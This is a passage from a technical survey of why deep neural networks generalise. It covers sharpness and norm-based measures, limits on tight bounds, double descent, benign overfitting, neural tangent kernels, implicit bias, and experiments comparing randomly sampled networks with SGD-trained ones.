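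Sharpness measures did best. They depend on how far the weights can move, in the worst direction, before the training error reaches 10%. When Jiang and colleagues scaled the movement to the size of each weight, the measure's average score was slightly higher than that of the true generalisation gap with a random error of 2 percentage points added. The path norm, which adds up products of squared weights along every route from input to output, correlated positively with the gap for all seven settings. Some measures of gradient noise and training speed were predictive too.

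A measure can have a good average and still fail badly in some settings. The unscaled sharpness bound has an average correlation of 0.40 but clearly gives the wrong answer when dropout changes. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a measure should be judged by its worst cases, because one that explains generalisation should give the right answer whichever setting changes. A measure that is always right in nine situations and always wrong in a tenth has an average correlation of 0.8, but its failure in the tenth is enough to show that it doesn't capture the cause of generalisation.

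One study made 1.6 million ranking comparisons with 24 measures and grouped the comparisons by how the networks differed. Each measure predicted the wrong direction in every comparison of at least one group. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of training-set size. This seems to conflict with Nagarajan and Kolter's result that bounds grew with training-set size. Batch size may explain the difference, since those bounds grew most clearly when SGD used very small batches.

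In 2020 Yiding Jiang and colleagues ran a competition on predicting generalisation at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Entrants wrote programs that took trained networks and their training data and returned a number for each network. The winners, Parth Natekar and Manik Sharma, measured how cleanly a network's internal representations separated the classes and how well it classified blends of training images from the same class. The blends work partly like an improvised test set. These measures can predict generalisation well, but they do not explain why one network separates the classes better than another.

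### Measures that change when the network does not

More recent tests have also found problems with measures that did fairly well in 2019. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on FashionMNIST and changed one training setting at a time. With SGD, the path norm started near $10^5$ and fell as they added data. With Adam, another common optimiser, at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and no longer fell steadily. Cutting Adam's learning rate by a factor of ten brought it back to between $10^5$ and $10^6$, but the test error hardly changed.

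The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted all its training data, falling slowly with SGD and rising about a hundredfold with Adam. One version of the PAC-Bayes measure changed less, but it had almost the same value for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks' test errors on them were very different.

Bounds and complexity measures fail partly because many different weights give the same function. Networks often contain normalisation layers that rescale their signals, so multiplying the weights before such a layer by ten may leave every prediction unchanged. Zhang and Louis prove that, in such networks, training with an exponentially growing learning rate can produce the same function at every step as ordinary training, but with much larger weights. Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights then grows while the test error stays the same.

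One objection is that a measure should respond to the optimiser, because optimisers differ in which solutions they find. Zhang and Louis accept this when changing the optimiser changes the predictions, but they criticise measures that vary by orders of magnitude when the predictions and the test error stay nearly the same.

### Why some bounds cannot be tight

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no bound computed from only the training set, the trained classifier and the hypothesis class can be uniformly tight in the overparameterised setting. A uniformly tight bound is close to the true error for every distribution and every learning algorithm. The paper defines a setting as overparameterised if the training set is too small for any algorithm to learn every function in the class.

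Suppose a network can fit every binary labelling of 10,000 images, all labellings are equally likely to be the true one, and the network is given the labels of 5,000 images. A lucky algorithm might return exactly the true labelling, with an error of 0. Another algorithm fits the 5,000 known labels and guesses the rest at random, so its error over all the images is about 25%. Someone who sees only the training set and the classifier cannot tell which algorithm produced it, because both classifiers are right on the known images and arbitrary on the others. Any estimate of the error is therefore off by at least 12.5 points for one of the algorithms. A valid upper bound has to allow for the 25%, so it is loose for the lucky algorithm.

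Like the no-free-lunch theorems, this argument treats all labellings as equally likely, but real labellings are not. Gastpar and colleagues see this as the reason to state assumptions, because a bound meant to hold for all data cannot also be tight on all of it. They argue that the result applies to VC, spectral-norm and path-norm bounds and to some compression bounds, but they acknowledge that others may disagree. One could also reply that a bound need not be uniformly tight, because anyone can calculate it for a particular network and see whether it is small. The theorem doesn't rule out certificates like those of Lotfi and colleagues, which are informative about individual networks.

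Knowing the algorithm helps in some cases but not all. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, worked out here for ten tosses per coin. Of 1,025 coins, 1,024 are fair and one always lands heads. We toss each coin ten times and pick the one with the most heads. The probability that exactly one fair coin also lands heads all ten times is about 37%. When that happens, the coin we pick is equally likely to be either of the two. Its true rate of heads is then either 100% or 50%, and the tosses contain no information about which, so we can't estimate the rate well even though we know exactly how we chose the coin.

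Gastpar and colleagues proved a similar limit for learning parities. With fewer examples than input bits, several parities usually fit, and the algorithm favours some of them over others. Its error is 0 if it picks the true parity and 50% otherwise, because two different parities disagree on half of all inputs. For deterministic algorithms of this kind with at least six examples, any estimate of the error will, for some parity, be off by at least 25 percentage points with a probability of more than 32%. So the preference that lets the algorithm succeed on some data also prevents us from verifying that success from the training set alone.

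The relevance to practical networks is uncertain. Some architectures can provably learn suitable sets of parities with SGD, but gradient descent usually fails on parities of many bits. Nobody has shown that image or language data pose the same problem.

### Assumptions that allow tight bounds

According to Gastpar and colleagues, a bound can avoid this problem either by specifying the distributions for which it is meant to be tight or by making assumptions about the algorithm that exclude cases like the parity learners.

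In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that an algorithm that prefers certain sets of very different functions is unstable and cannot have a tight bound. A tight bound does exist if removing a block of training examples barely changes the algorithm's loss. The estimate behind this bound comes from training on the remaining examples and testing on the removed ones.

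They also relate the tightness of a bound to the variance of the true error once the training set is known. Under squared error, the best estimate is the average true error over all the distributions that could have produced the training set, and the variance measures the uncertainty that remains. This variance must be small for a bound to be tight, but calculating it requires knowing which distributions are plausible, and nobody can list them for photographs or text.

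Feldman and colleagues show that we can sometimes estimate a model's error on new examples from its training set, even when the model has memorised that whole set. Their model consists of a simple base classifier and a list of the training examples that the classifier gets wrong, with the correct labels, so its training error is always 0. It gets a new example wrong only when the base classifier does and the example is not on the list.

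Feldman and colleagues estimate how often this happens by adapting a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. In Good's method, the chance that the next draw is new is roughly the fraction of the sample that has appeared exactly once. Feldman and colleagues count only the examples that appear once and that the base classifier gets wrong. If there are 700 of these among 10,000 training examples, the estimated error is 7%. They proved that this estimate is accurate for any distribution if the base classifier comes from a class whose VC dimension is small compared with the number of examples, or if the region where it errs contains little information about the particular training set.

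A deep network is not already separated into a simple base classifier and a list of exceptions. A copy saved early in training might serve as the base classifier, because networks tend to learn patterns before they memorise wrong labels. To use the theorem, someone would still have to show that this copy meets one of the two conditions.

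## Linear regression and very wide networks, where the mathematics can be solved

We can calculate the test error of linear regression before training, which nobody can do for most neural networks. The calculation works even when the model has more parameters than examples and fits every noisy label exactly. The same mathematics applies to very wide networks if their weights are scaled so that training hardly changes their internal features. Most networks in practical use do change their features, and the theory for them is much less complete.

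### Which solution gradient descent finds

A linear model predicts $w \cdot x$, where $x$ is a list of $p$ features and $w$ is a list of $p$ weights. If there are fewer examples than weights, infinitely many choices of $w$ usually fit the data exactly. Gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, converges to the one with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

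To see why, note that each update adds multiples of the training inputs to $w$. Starting from zero, $w$ therefore always has the form $\sum_i \alpha_i x_i$. Now take any other weights $w'$ that fit the data, and let $v = w' - w$. Both sets of weights give the same predictions on the training inputs, so $v \cdot x_i = 0$ for every $i$. This makes $v$ perpendicular to $w$, and by Pythagoras' theorem

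$$\|w'\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + \|v\|^2.$$

Suppose the only training example is $x = (1, 2)$ with target 5. Gradient descent from zero ends at $w = (1, 2)$, whose squared length is 5. The weights $(5, 0)$ also fit, but their squared length is 25.

Where gradient descent ends depends on where it starts. Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, show that training never changes the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to the data. If we start at $(4, -2)$, gradient descent ends at $(5, 0)$. They describe a similar result for classification when a flat boundary can separate the two classes and the loss is of a common type, such as the logistic loss. The weights then grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the boundary with the largest margin.

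This preference for short solutions is implicit regularisation, since no term in the loss favours them. Sharpness, which ranked neural networks fairly well, cannot explain the preference because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the loss of a linear model has the same curvature at every solution.

### The error on both sides of the threshold

Suppose the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is $\beta \cdot x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The strength of the signal is $r^2 = \|\beta\|^2$. The excess risk is the average squared error on new examples minus $\sigma^2$, which no predictor can avoid. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated it for the minimum-norm solution when $n$ and $p$ are both large. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak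 features*, found an exact formula for Gaussian features and any $n$ and $p$. When the model uses all the relevant features, it is

$$\text{excess risk} = \begin{cases} \sigma^2\,\dfrac{p}{n-p-1} & \text{if } p \le n-2,\\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac{n}{p}\right) + \sigma^2\,\dfrac{n}{p-n-1} & \text{if } p \ge n+2. \end{cases}$$

It is infinite for the three values of $p$ in between. The table gives the results for 100 examples with $\sigma^2 = r^2 = 1$.

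| Parameters | Error from missed signal | Error from fitted noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 110 | 0.09 | 11.11 | 11.20 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.01 |

With 100 parameters, exactly one set of weights fits the 100 noisy targets. Some combinations of features barely vary in the sample, so matching the noise along them takes huge weights. With 1,000 parameters, the model can spread the same adjustment over many small weights, so fitting the noise adds little error to its predictions. But 100 examples determine $\beta$ along only 100 of 1,000 dimensions, so on average the solution misses 90% of the signal.

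A model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 1, and the regression does better only with fewer than 50 parameters. As parameters are added, the regression's excess risk rises from near zero to infinity at the threshold, then falls continuously towards 1 without ever going below it.

A stronger signal helps a little. If $r^2 = 5$, the large-sample formula gives a minimum risk beyond the threshold of about 3.5, at 181 parameters, which is below the risk of 5 from always predicting zero. The risk then climbs back towards 5. Using 10 parameters would still give a much lower risk of 0.11.

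In this setting, fitting the noise exactly is never the best choice. Ridge regression adds a penalty on $\|w\|^2$. Hastie and colleagues prove that with the best penalty strength, it has lower test error than the minimum-norm solution at every ratio of parameters to examples, and the peak in test error disappears.

### Data on which more parameters help

Each row of the table describes a different problem, with the true signal spread over more features than in the row before. In practice, a larger model often captures part of the signal that a smaller one leaves out. Belkin and colleagues give an example with 100 relevant features, 40 examples, a signal strength of 1 and a noise variance of 1/25. By their formula, the excess risk of a model that uses a random selection of the features is 1 with no features, 1.68 with 20, infinite near 40 and 0.63 with all 100. The largest model is the best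 because any relevant feature that a model omits acts as extra noise.

If the model instead adds the features in order of importance, and the squared coefficients fall as $1/j^2$, the error falls, rises to infinity and falls again, which is a full double descent. The excess risk is lowest at 14 features, where it is about 0.08. So someone who knows which features matter does best with a small model. Belkin and colleagues argue that random selection is closer to much of machine learning, where there are many features and each is weak.

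Hastie and colleagues also studied data in which a few hidden variables determine the target, and every observed feature is a noisy measurement of them. Each extra feature helps average out the measurement noise. In their examples with 20 hidden variables, the error beyond the threshold keeps falling as features are added and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many. With enough features, the best ridge penalty is zero, so adding a penalty doesn't improve on the solution that fits every label.

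### Double descent in neural networks

Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal introduced the term "double descent" in 2019 for a pattern they found in random forests, small neural networks and models with random features. Physicists and statisticians had already seen the peak, in work that Belkin and colleagues trace to 1989. Wilson also points to this earlier work and adds that, past the peak, larger models can be more compressible.

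For deep networks, the number of parameters doesn't reliably predict where the peak occurs. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues (2020) defined the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. This depends on network size, training length and regularisation strength, so a peak can appear as any of these varies, as Lafon and Thomas describe. Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels wrong. Test error rose around the point where training could only just fit the data, both when they widened the network and when they trained it for longer.

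More data can also make predictions worse. In the regression formula with 90 parameters and $\sigma^2 = r^2 = 1$, going from 50 to 100 examples raises the excess risk from 1.7 to 10, because the threshold moves from 50 parameters to 100, closer to the model's 90. The hypothesis for neural networks in "Deep Double Descent" is less precise. It covers models whose effective complexity is "sufficiently" smaller or larger than the number of examples, but gives no way to calculate how much smaller or larger it must be.

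### When fitting noise is harmless

Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler (2020) worked out when the minimum-norm solution can fit noisy labels and still predict almost as well as possible. They called this benign overfitting. Their conditions, in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, concern the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of the features' covariance matrix, which measure how much the data vary in each direction. They define two effective ranks for the directions after the $k$-th:

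$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

If $m$ directions remain and all have the same variance, both ranks equal $m$. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a constant times $n$. Overfitting is benign if, as $n$ grows, the ratios

$$\frac{r_0}{n}, \qquad \frac{k^*}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}$$

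all go to zero. In words, the total variance must be small compared with $n$ times the variance of the strongest direction, there must be few strong directions, and the weak ones must far outnumber the examples.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, with 10 strong directions, each with variance 1, and a million weak directions, each with variance 0.00001. Only the strong directions affect the target. Then $r_0 = 20$, $k^* = 10$ and $R_{10}$ is a million, so the three ratios are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.001.

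The weak part of each input has a squared length of about 10, but the weak parts of two different inputs have a dot product of only about 0.01. The model can therefore use only the weak directions to change its prediction for one training example by 1, while changing its prediction for any other input by about 0.001. This lets it memorise the noise in all 1,000 labels. The small changes to other predictions have random signs, so they add only about 0.1% of the noise variance to the error on new examples. Estimating the 10 strong weights from noisy data adds about 1%.

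Isotropic data fail the conditions because $r_0 = p$, which is larger than $n$ whenever the model can fit every training point. Such data have no directions with higher variance than the rest in which the model could store the signal.

Real networks usually fall between harmless and disastrous overfitting. Neil Mallinar, James Simon and colleagues (2022) call this tempered overfitting in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*. As the training set grows, the error of a tempered method settles at a finite level above the best possible. One simple tempered method copies the label of the nearest training example. If there are two classes and 10% of the training labels are wrong at random, this method ends up wrong on about 10% of new examples, even when the true classes are perfectly predictable.

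For regression, they showed that how fast the eigenvalues fall determines which behaviour occurs. If $\lambda_i$ is proportional to $i^{-a}$ with $a > 1$, the error settles at $a$ times the noise variance. They found that deep networks trained until they fit noisy labels were tempered, while those stopped early were close to benign. This matches the random-label experiments, in which test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. So benign overfitting does occur, but not usually in networks that have fitted noise.

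### Kernels, and the limits of the smallest norm

The minimum-norm solution depends on the training inputs only through their dot products. Substituting $w = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$ into the condition that the model fits every example gives

$$K\alpha = y, \qquad K_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j.$$

We can replace the dot product with another measure of similarity, called a kernel. Doing so is equivalent to using a different and possibly infinite list of features. However long that list is, we only have to solve $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns.

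Zhang and colleagues did this for whole image collections. For MNIST, the matrix $K$ took up 30 gigabytes, and a workstation solved the equations in less than three minutes. With a kernel on the raw pixels, the solution fitted every training label and misclassified 1.2% of test images. When they preprocessed the images with Gabor wavelets, which are filters that respond to edges and stripes, the error halved to 0.6%. Adding a regularisation penalty improved neither result.

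On CIFAR-10, a kernel method on raw pixels had a test error of 46%. Passing the images through a convolutional network with 32,000 random, untrained filters lowered this to 17%, and adding a penalty lowered it to 15%. Inception, the best network tested, had an error of 14% without augmentation or weight decay, so a linear method with well-chosen fixed features was almost as accurate.

On MNIST, the wavelets halved the error but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. The norm should have fallen if a small norm were what made a solution generalise, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is only a small part of the explanation. The two norms are not on a common scale because they belong to different feature spaces. The comparison does show that the minimum-norm rule selects among solutions once the features are fixed, but does not help choose the features.

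### Why a very wide network trains like a linear model

In 2018, Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that a sufficiently wide neural network, with its weights scaled in a particular way, also trains like a linear model with fixed features. A network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units shows how this happens:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \max\{0,\, w_j \cdot x\}.$$

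Each $a_j$ is fixed at 1 or −1 at random, and training adjusts only the weights $w_j$. If every unit's weights move by a distance $\delta$ in a helpful direction, the output changes by roughly $m \times \delta/\sqrt{m} = \delta\sqrt{m}$. Changing the output by 1 therefore requires each unit's weights to move only about $1/\sqrt{m}$. With a million units that is 0.001, while the starting weights are of order 1. Hardly any unit switches between on and off for a given input, so the output is almost a linear function of the weights throughout training.

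The features of this linear model are the gradients of the output with respect to the weights at the start of training. The dot product of two inputs' features is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For this network, it equals $x \cdot x'$ multiplied by the share of hidden units that are active on both inputs. As the width grows, this share approaches a value that doesn't depend on the random starting weights. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, that value is one third, so the kernel approaches $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{6}$.

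Because the kernel stays fixed, we can solve the whole course of training from its initial values, as the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains. Let $e$ be the list of errors on the training examples. With small steps and squared loss,

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -Ke,$$

up to a choice of time units. The part of the error along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$. With eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1, after one unit of time the first part has almost vanished and about 90% of the second remains. If the true pattern lies mostly along large eigenvalues, the network learns it before it fits the noise, which would explain why early stopping helps.

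If $K$ has no zero eigenvalue, all the training errors go to zero. Several groups used this to prove that gradient descent on wide networks reaches a perfect fit, even though the loss surface is not convex.

The theory also gives an error bound that we can calculate before training. Sanjeev Arora, Simon Du and colleagues (2019) proved that for wide networks like this one, inputs of length 1 and labels of 1 or −1, the test loss is at most about

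$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^{T}K^{-1}y}{n}},$$

where $y$ is the list of training labels. If the labels vary only along eigenvectors with eigenvalues of at least 200, the bound is at most 0.1. Random labels spread over all the eigenvectors. The eigenvalues of this kernel add up to $n/2$, so their average is one half, and for random labels the bound is typically at least 2, which is vacuous if the loss cannot exceed 1. Unlike VC dimension, the bound can therefore distinguish labels with a pattern from labels without one. For this idealised kind of network, there is a theory that predicts generalisation in advance.

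### What feature learning adds

A network trains lazily if its weights stay close to their starting values. Width alone doesn't make a network lazy. If we divide the output by $m$ instead of $\sqrt{m}$, each unit has to move by a distance of about 1 to change the output by 1, so the features can change no matter how wide the network is.

Lazy networks tend to be less accurate on images. In 2019, Arora and colleagues calculated the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. It classified 77% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about 6 points less than ordinary networks of the same design trained without extras such as batch normalisation. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues raised the accuracy of such kernels to 89% with data augmentation and better preprocessing. The most accurate trained networks exceed 99%, helped by pretraining on other images. Lazy networks can do better than ordinary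 ones on small tables of data. In another study, Arora and colleagues found that an NTK classifier beat both random forests and ordinary neural networks on a standard collection of such tables.

Sparse parities, whose labels depend on only a few secret input bits, show why fixed features can severely limit learning. With three secret bits out of 100, there are 161,700 possible parities, all uncorrelated with one another. After training on $n$ examples, any kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of $n$ functions, one for each training input, and these functions do not depend on the labels. Together they can capture at most a share $n/161{,}700$ of each parity on average, or about 6% with 10,000 examples. For a typical secret set, the method's squared error is therefore at least about 94% of the error from always predicting zero.

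This holds for every fixed kernel, including that of an infinitely wide lazy network. A network that learns features can avoid this limitation by increasing the weights on the three relevant bits, which changes the kernel. SGD can do this when the parity involves few bits.

Hastie and colleagues acknowledge the same restriction in their results. Their formulas extend to some non-linear models, such as regression on the outputs of a random hidden layer, but the features are fixed in advance. They warn that learning the features could considerably change how an interpolating model behaves.

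### Letting the kernel change

Litman and Guo allow the kernel to change during training. At any moment, the network has a tangent kernel, built from its current gradients, that determines how the next small step will change the outputs. In one of their experiments, the kernel's distance from its starting value reached 4.8 times the kernel's original size and was 2.4 times that size at the end. In a lazy network, the change would be close to zero.

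They add up the kernel's effect over all of training and divide the possible directions of error on the training set into two groups. The *signal channel* contains the directions in which training reduced the loss, and the *reservoir* contains those in which it never did. Suppose the training set includes the same photograph twice, labelled 1 and 0. The network always gives both copies the same output. Training can change the sum of the two outputs but not their difference, so the disagreement between the labels lies in the reservoir.

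Error in the reservoir has no effect on any test prediction. An error changes the network's parameters only through the gradients of the training outputs, and for an error in the reservoir these contributions cancel at every moment, so the parameters don't change. Litman and Guo also prove an approximate version of this result. If training could reduce the loss only slightly in some direction, error in that direction can have only a limited effect on test predictions.

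Under squared loss, the formulas imply that the reservoir is empty once training has removed every component of the error. The original puzzle concerns networks that fit every label, including wrong ones. The noise they have fitted is therefore in the signal channel, where the reservoir theorem gives no protection against it.

For that noise they have a separate argument about SGD. Let $T$ be the number of steps multiplied by the step size $\eta$, and let $b$ be the batch size. The effect on test predictions of a pattern that also holds for new data grows in proportion to $T$, while the effect of noise grows at most as

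$$\frac{T}{\sqrt{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\eta T}{b}},$$

up to constants. The square-root term comes from the random choice of batches, whose effects partly cancel. The other term comes from accidents of the training set, which push the same way on every pass. With 50,000 examples, 10,000 steps of size 0.01 and batches of 100, $T$ is 100, and the two noise terms are about 0.45 and 0.1. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the constants could differ greatly.

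The $T/\sqrt{n}$ term also depends on the assumption that replacing two training examples barely changes the relevant gradients. This is a form of stability, and showing that deep networks have it is much of the difficulty of explaining generalisation. Identifying a direction as noise also requires knowing the average gradient on new data.

Another of their theorems shows that, under squared loss, the change in the test predictions is exactly a fixed matrix times the change in the training predictions, however much the kernel changes. In their experiment, the matrix reproduced the test changes with a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 16.5%. But calculating the matrix requires the gradients at both training and test inputs throughout the run. Anyone who has these already knows how the test predictions changed, so the theorem can't be used to predict the outcome of a new run.

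We can use the theory to predict which directions a network will learn, and how fast, only when the kernel stays fixed, because the initial kernel then determines both. Once the kernel changes, nobody can work out the signal channel without training the network. Litman and Guo give no method for predicting how the kernel will change from the data and architecture.

During training, the theory does suggest something that researchers can test. Litman and Guo derive a rule for when a parameter should change. If its gradient has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across a batch of $b$ examples, the rule updates it only when

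$$\mu^2 > \frac{\sigma^2}{b-1}.$$

With 101 examples, the mean gradient must be more than a tenth of the standard deviation to pass the test. Updates that fail are more likely to reflect individual examples than a shared pattern. The derivation assumes that the network has not trained on the batch before, which is false after the first pass through the data.

They tested versions of this rule on three tasks. On division modulo 97, where networks often memorise the training answers long before they generalise, a small transformer reached 95% accuracy on held-out problems after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for AdamW, a standard optimiser. When they fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on human preferences, 30% of which they had reversed, its accuracy at judging preferences rose from 56.6% to 64.1%. A network that solves a physics equation from noisy starting data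 reached a target accuracy in 2.4 times fewer steps.

These results support the idea that generalisation depends on whether different training examples would change the parameters in similar ways. But Chatterjee and Zielinski's account of aligned gradients suggests much the same rule, so the experiments do not specifically favour the division into a signal channel and a reservoir.

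## Networks found by random sampling instead of training

Accounts based on aligned gradients attribute generalisation to how gradient descent moves through parameter space. Wilson favours another possible explanation, the volume hypothesis, under which good solutions take up far more of that space than bad ones. Researchers have tested this by drawing networks at random and keeping those that fit the training data. In the small cases where this is feasible, the networks kept do much better than chance, but trained networks do better still.

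### What gradient descent prefers

Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent tends toward the widest margin in linear classification. This comes from the shape of the logistic loss. The loss on a correctly classified example with a large score $s$ is about $e^{-s}$, so an example with a score of 10 has about 22,000 times the loss of one with a score of 20. As the weights grow, all the scores rise, and the examples closest to the boundary come to determine almost the whole gradient.

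Convergence to the widest-margin solution is slow. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that the distance from this solution after $T$ steps is generally of order $1/\log T$, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps. He adds that good generalisation can come much sooner, because most examples already have a large enough margin.

The theory is weaker for non-linear networks. For ReLU networks without skip connections and with few or no bias terms, gradient descent converges to a point that meets the necessary conditions for the widest margin relative to the size of the parameters, but that point may not be the best even among nearby points. For networks with skip connections, such as ResNets, Vardi reports that nobody understands the implicit bias of gradient descent well.

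Gradient descent can also be biased towards matrices of low rank, which combine only a few independent patterns. Suppose we fill in the missing entries of a table of film ratings by writing the table as a product of two matrices. Even if these matrices are large enough to produce any table, gradient descent from a small starting point tends to find one of low rank. The strength of each pattern is a product of two factors, and each factor grows at a rate proportional to the size of the other. If two patterns have strengths of 2 and 1 in the data, and all the factors start at 0.001, the weaker pattern has a strength of only about 0.001 when the stronger one reaches 1.

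In 2017, Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that this process minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues later found cases where it doesn't. So it is hard to say exactly what gradient descent minimises, even in this simple model.

### Flat minima

In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that a network generalises better if its loss stays low when its parameters change a little. Such a solution is called a flat minimum. If SGD tends to settle in flat minima, this could explain why the networks it trains generalise.

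Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that flatness can change even when the function stays the same. For example, the network $a\max\{0, wx\}$ with one training example, $x = 1$ with target 1, has squared loss $\tfrac12(aw-1)^2$ when $w$ is positive. At $a = w = 1$, the loss has a curvature of 1 in the direction of each parameter. At $w = 100$ and $a = 0.01$, each input still gives the same output as before, but the curvature in the direction of $a$ is 10,000.

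Scaling the measure to the size of each weight removes this problem, and scaled sharpness did well in Jiang and colleagues' comparison of convolutional networks. But in 2023 Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found that such measures did not reliably predict generalisation in more modern networks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) still describes the link between flatness and generalisation as fairly robust, and notes that it has inspired optimisers that search for flat minima.

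Whether flat solutions generalise can depend on small details of the architecture. When two-layer ReLU networks learn the parity of two input bits, every flattest solution provably generalises if the hidden units have no biases, but if they have biases, at least one flattest solution fails on every unseen input.

### Removing the noise, then the gradient

The noise from random batches does not seem essential. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient descent on the whole training set at once, and matched SGD after adding explicit regularisation. Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, studied training that uses each example only once, and concluded that SGD's noise then helps only by reducing the computation each step needs.

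Networks can also generalise well when trained with very different optimisers. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained a convolutional network with 11 gradient methods and two methods that don't use gradients. All 13 resulting networks generalised far better than a linear model. But some ways of fitting the data generalise badly. *On the loss landscape of a class of deep neural networks* (2018) gives the example of setting every layer except the last at random and solving linear equations for the last layer. The resulting network fits the training set perfectly but overfits, while training the whole network with SGD generalises well.

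In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used a method they call guess and check. They redrew every weight at random between −1 and 1 until the network labelled every training image correctly. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. They reported that the random networks had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD, although LeNet could also fit the training images with other weights that misclassified 10,000 test images.

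The training sets had only 2 to 32 images, because the number of guesses needed rises quickly as images are added. Coin tosses would correctly label 16 images from two classes about once in 65,000 attempts, and 32 images about once in 4 billion. Labelling 30 images from ten classes correctly at random would take about $10^{30}$ attempts.

The comparison with SGD also depended on matching networks by training loss. Chiang and colleagues rescaled the weights in each layer, then compared networks with similar training losses. They acknowledged that SGD does much better without this matching, because most of the random networks have higher losses.

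### Width helps SGD but not guessing

Peleg and Hein's *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) showed that the apparent tie between random sampling and SGD came largely from poor starting weights for SGD. Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks from each method, all of which correctly classified the same 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. The randomly sampled networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on test images. The SGD-trained networks averaged 83.6% with the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, but 96.3% with standard ones.

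Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradient then almost vanishes, and SGD stops before widening the margin. Guess and check does not have this problem, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change a ReLU network's classifications.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random networks that already fitted all 16 training images. Further training raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. This is strong evidence that SGD adds a bias of its own, since the networks made no training errors before or after the further training.

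They then varied the width of LeNet on MNIST, which took it from 269 to 43,746 parameters. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but networks found by random sampling had about the same accuracy at every width. The chance that a random network fitted the data also hardly changed with width. The benefit of width in these experiments therefore came from SGD.

Adding layers, by contrast, made random networks less accurate and less likely to fit the data, while networks trained by SGD either got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, and limit the conclusion to very small training sets. In matrix factorisation, random sampling provably generalises better as depth increases, so depth does not always make random sampling worse.

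### What happens with more data

Entao Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the volumes of good and bad solutions with methods from molecular dynamics. On larger training sets, the most common solutions often generalised at least as well as SGD's. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the size of the training set explains the disagreement with Peleg and Hein. They tested this on networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1, trained on 30, 300 or 600 images from ten classes.

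Random guessing would not work at this size, so the study used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count rare states. The algorithm moves from one network to another by flipping a few weights at a time. Each time it reaches a combination of training and test accuracy, it adds a penalty that makes later visits to that combination less likely. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the accumulated penalties show how many networks have each combination. The longest run took 645 hours.

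The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the smallest of the three networks. "Random" is the most common accuracy among all networks that fit the training set.

| Data set | Training images | Random | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
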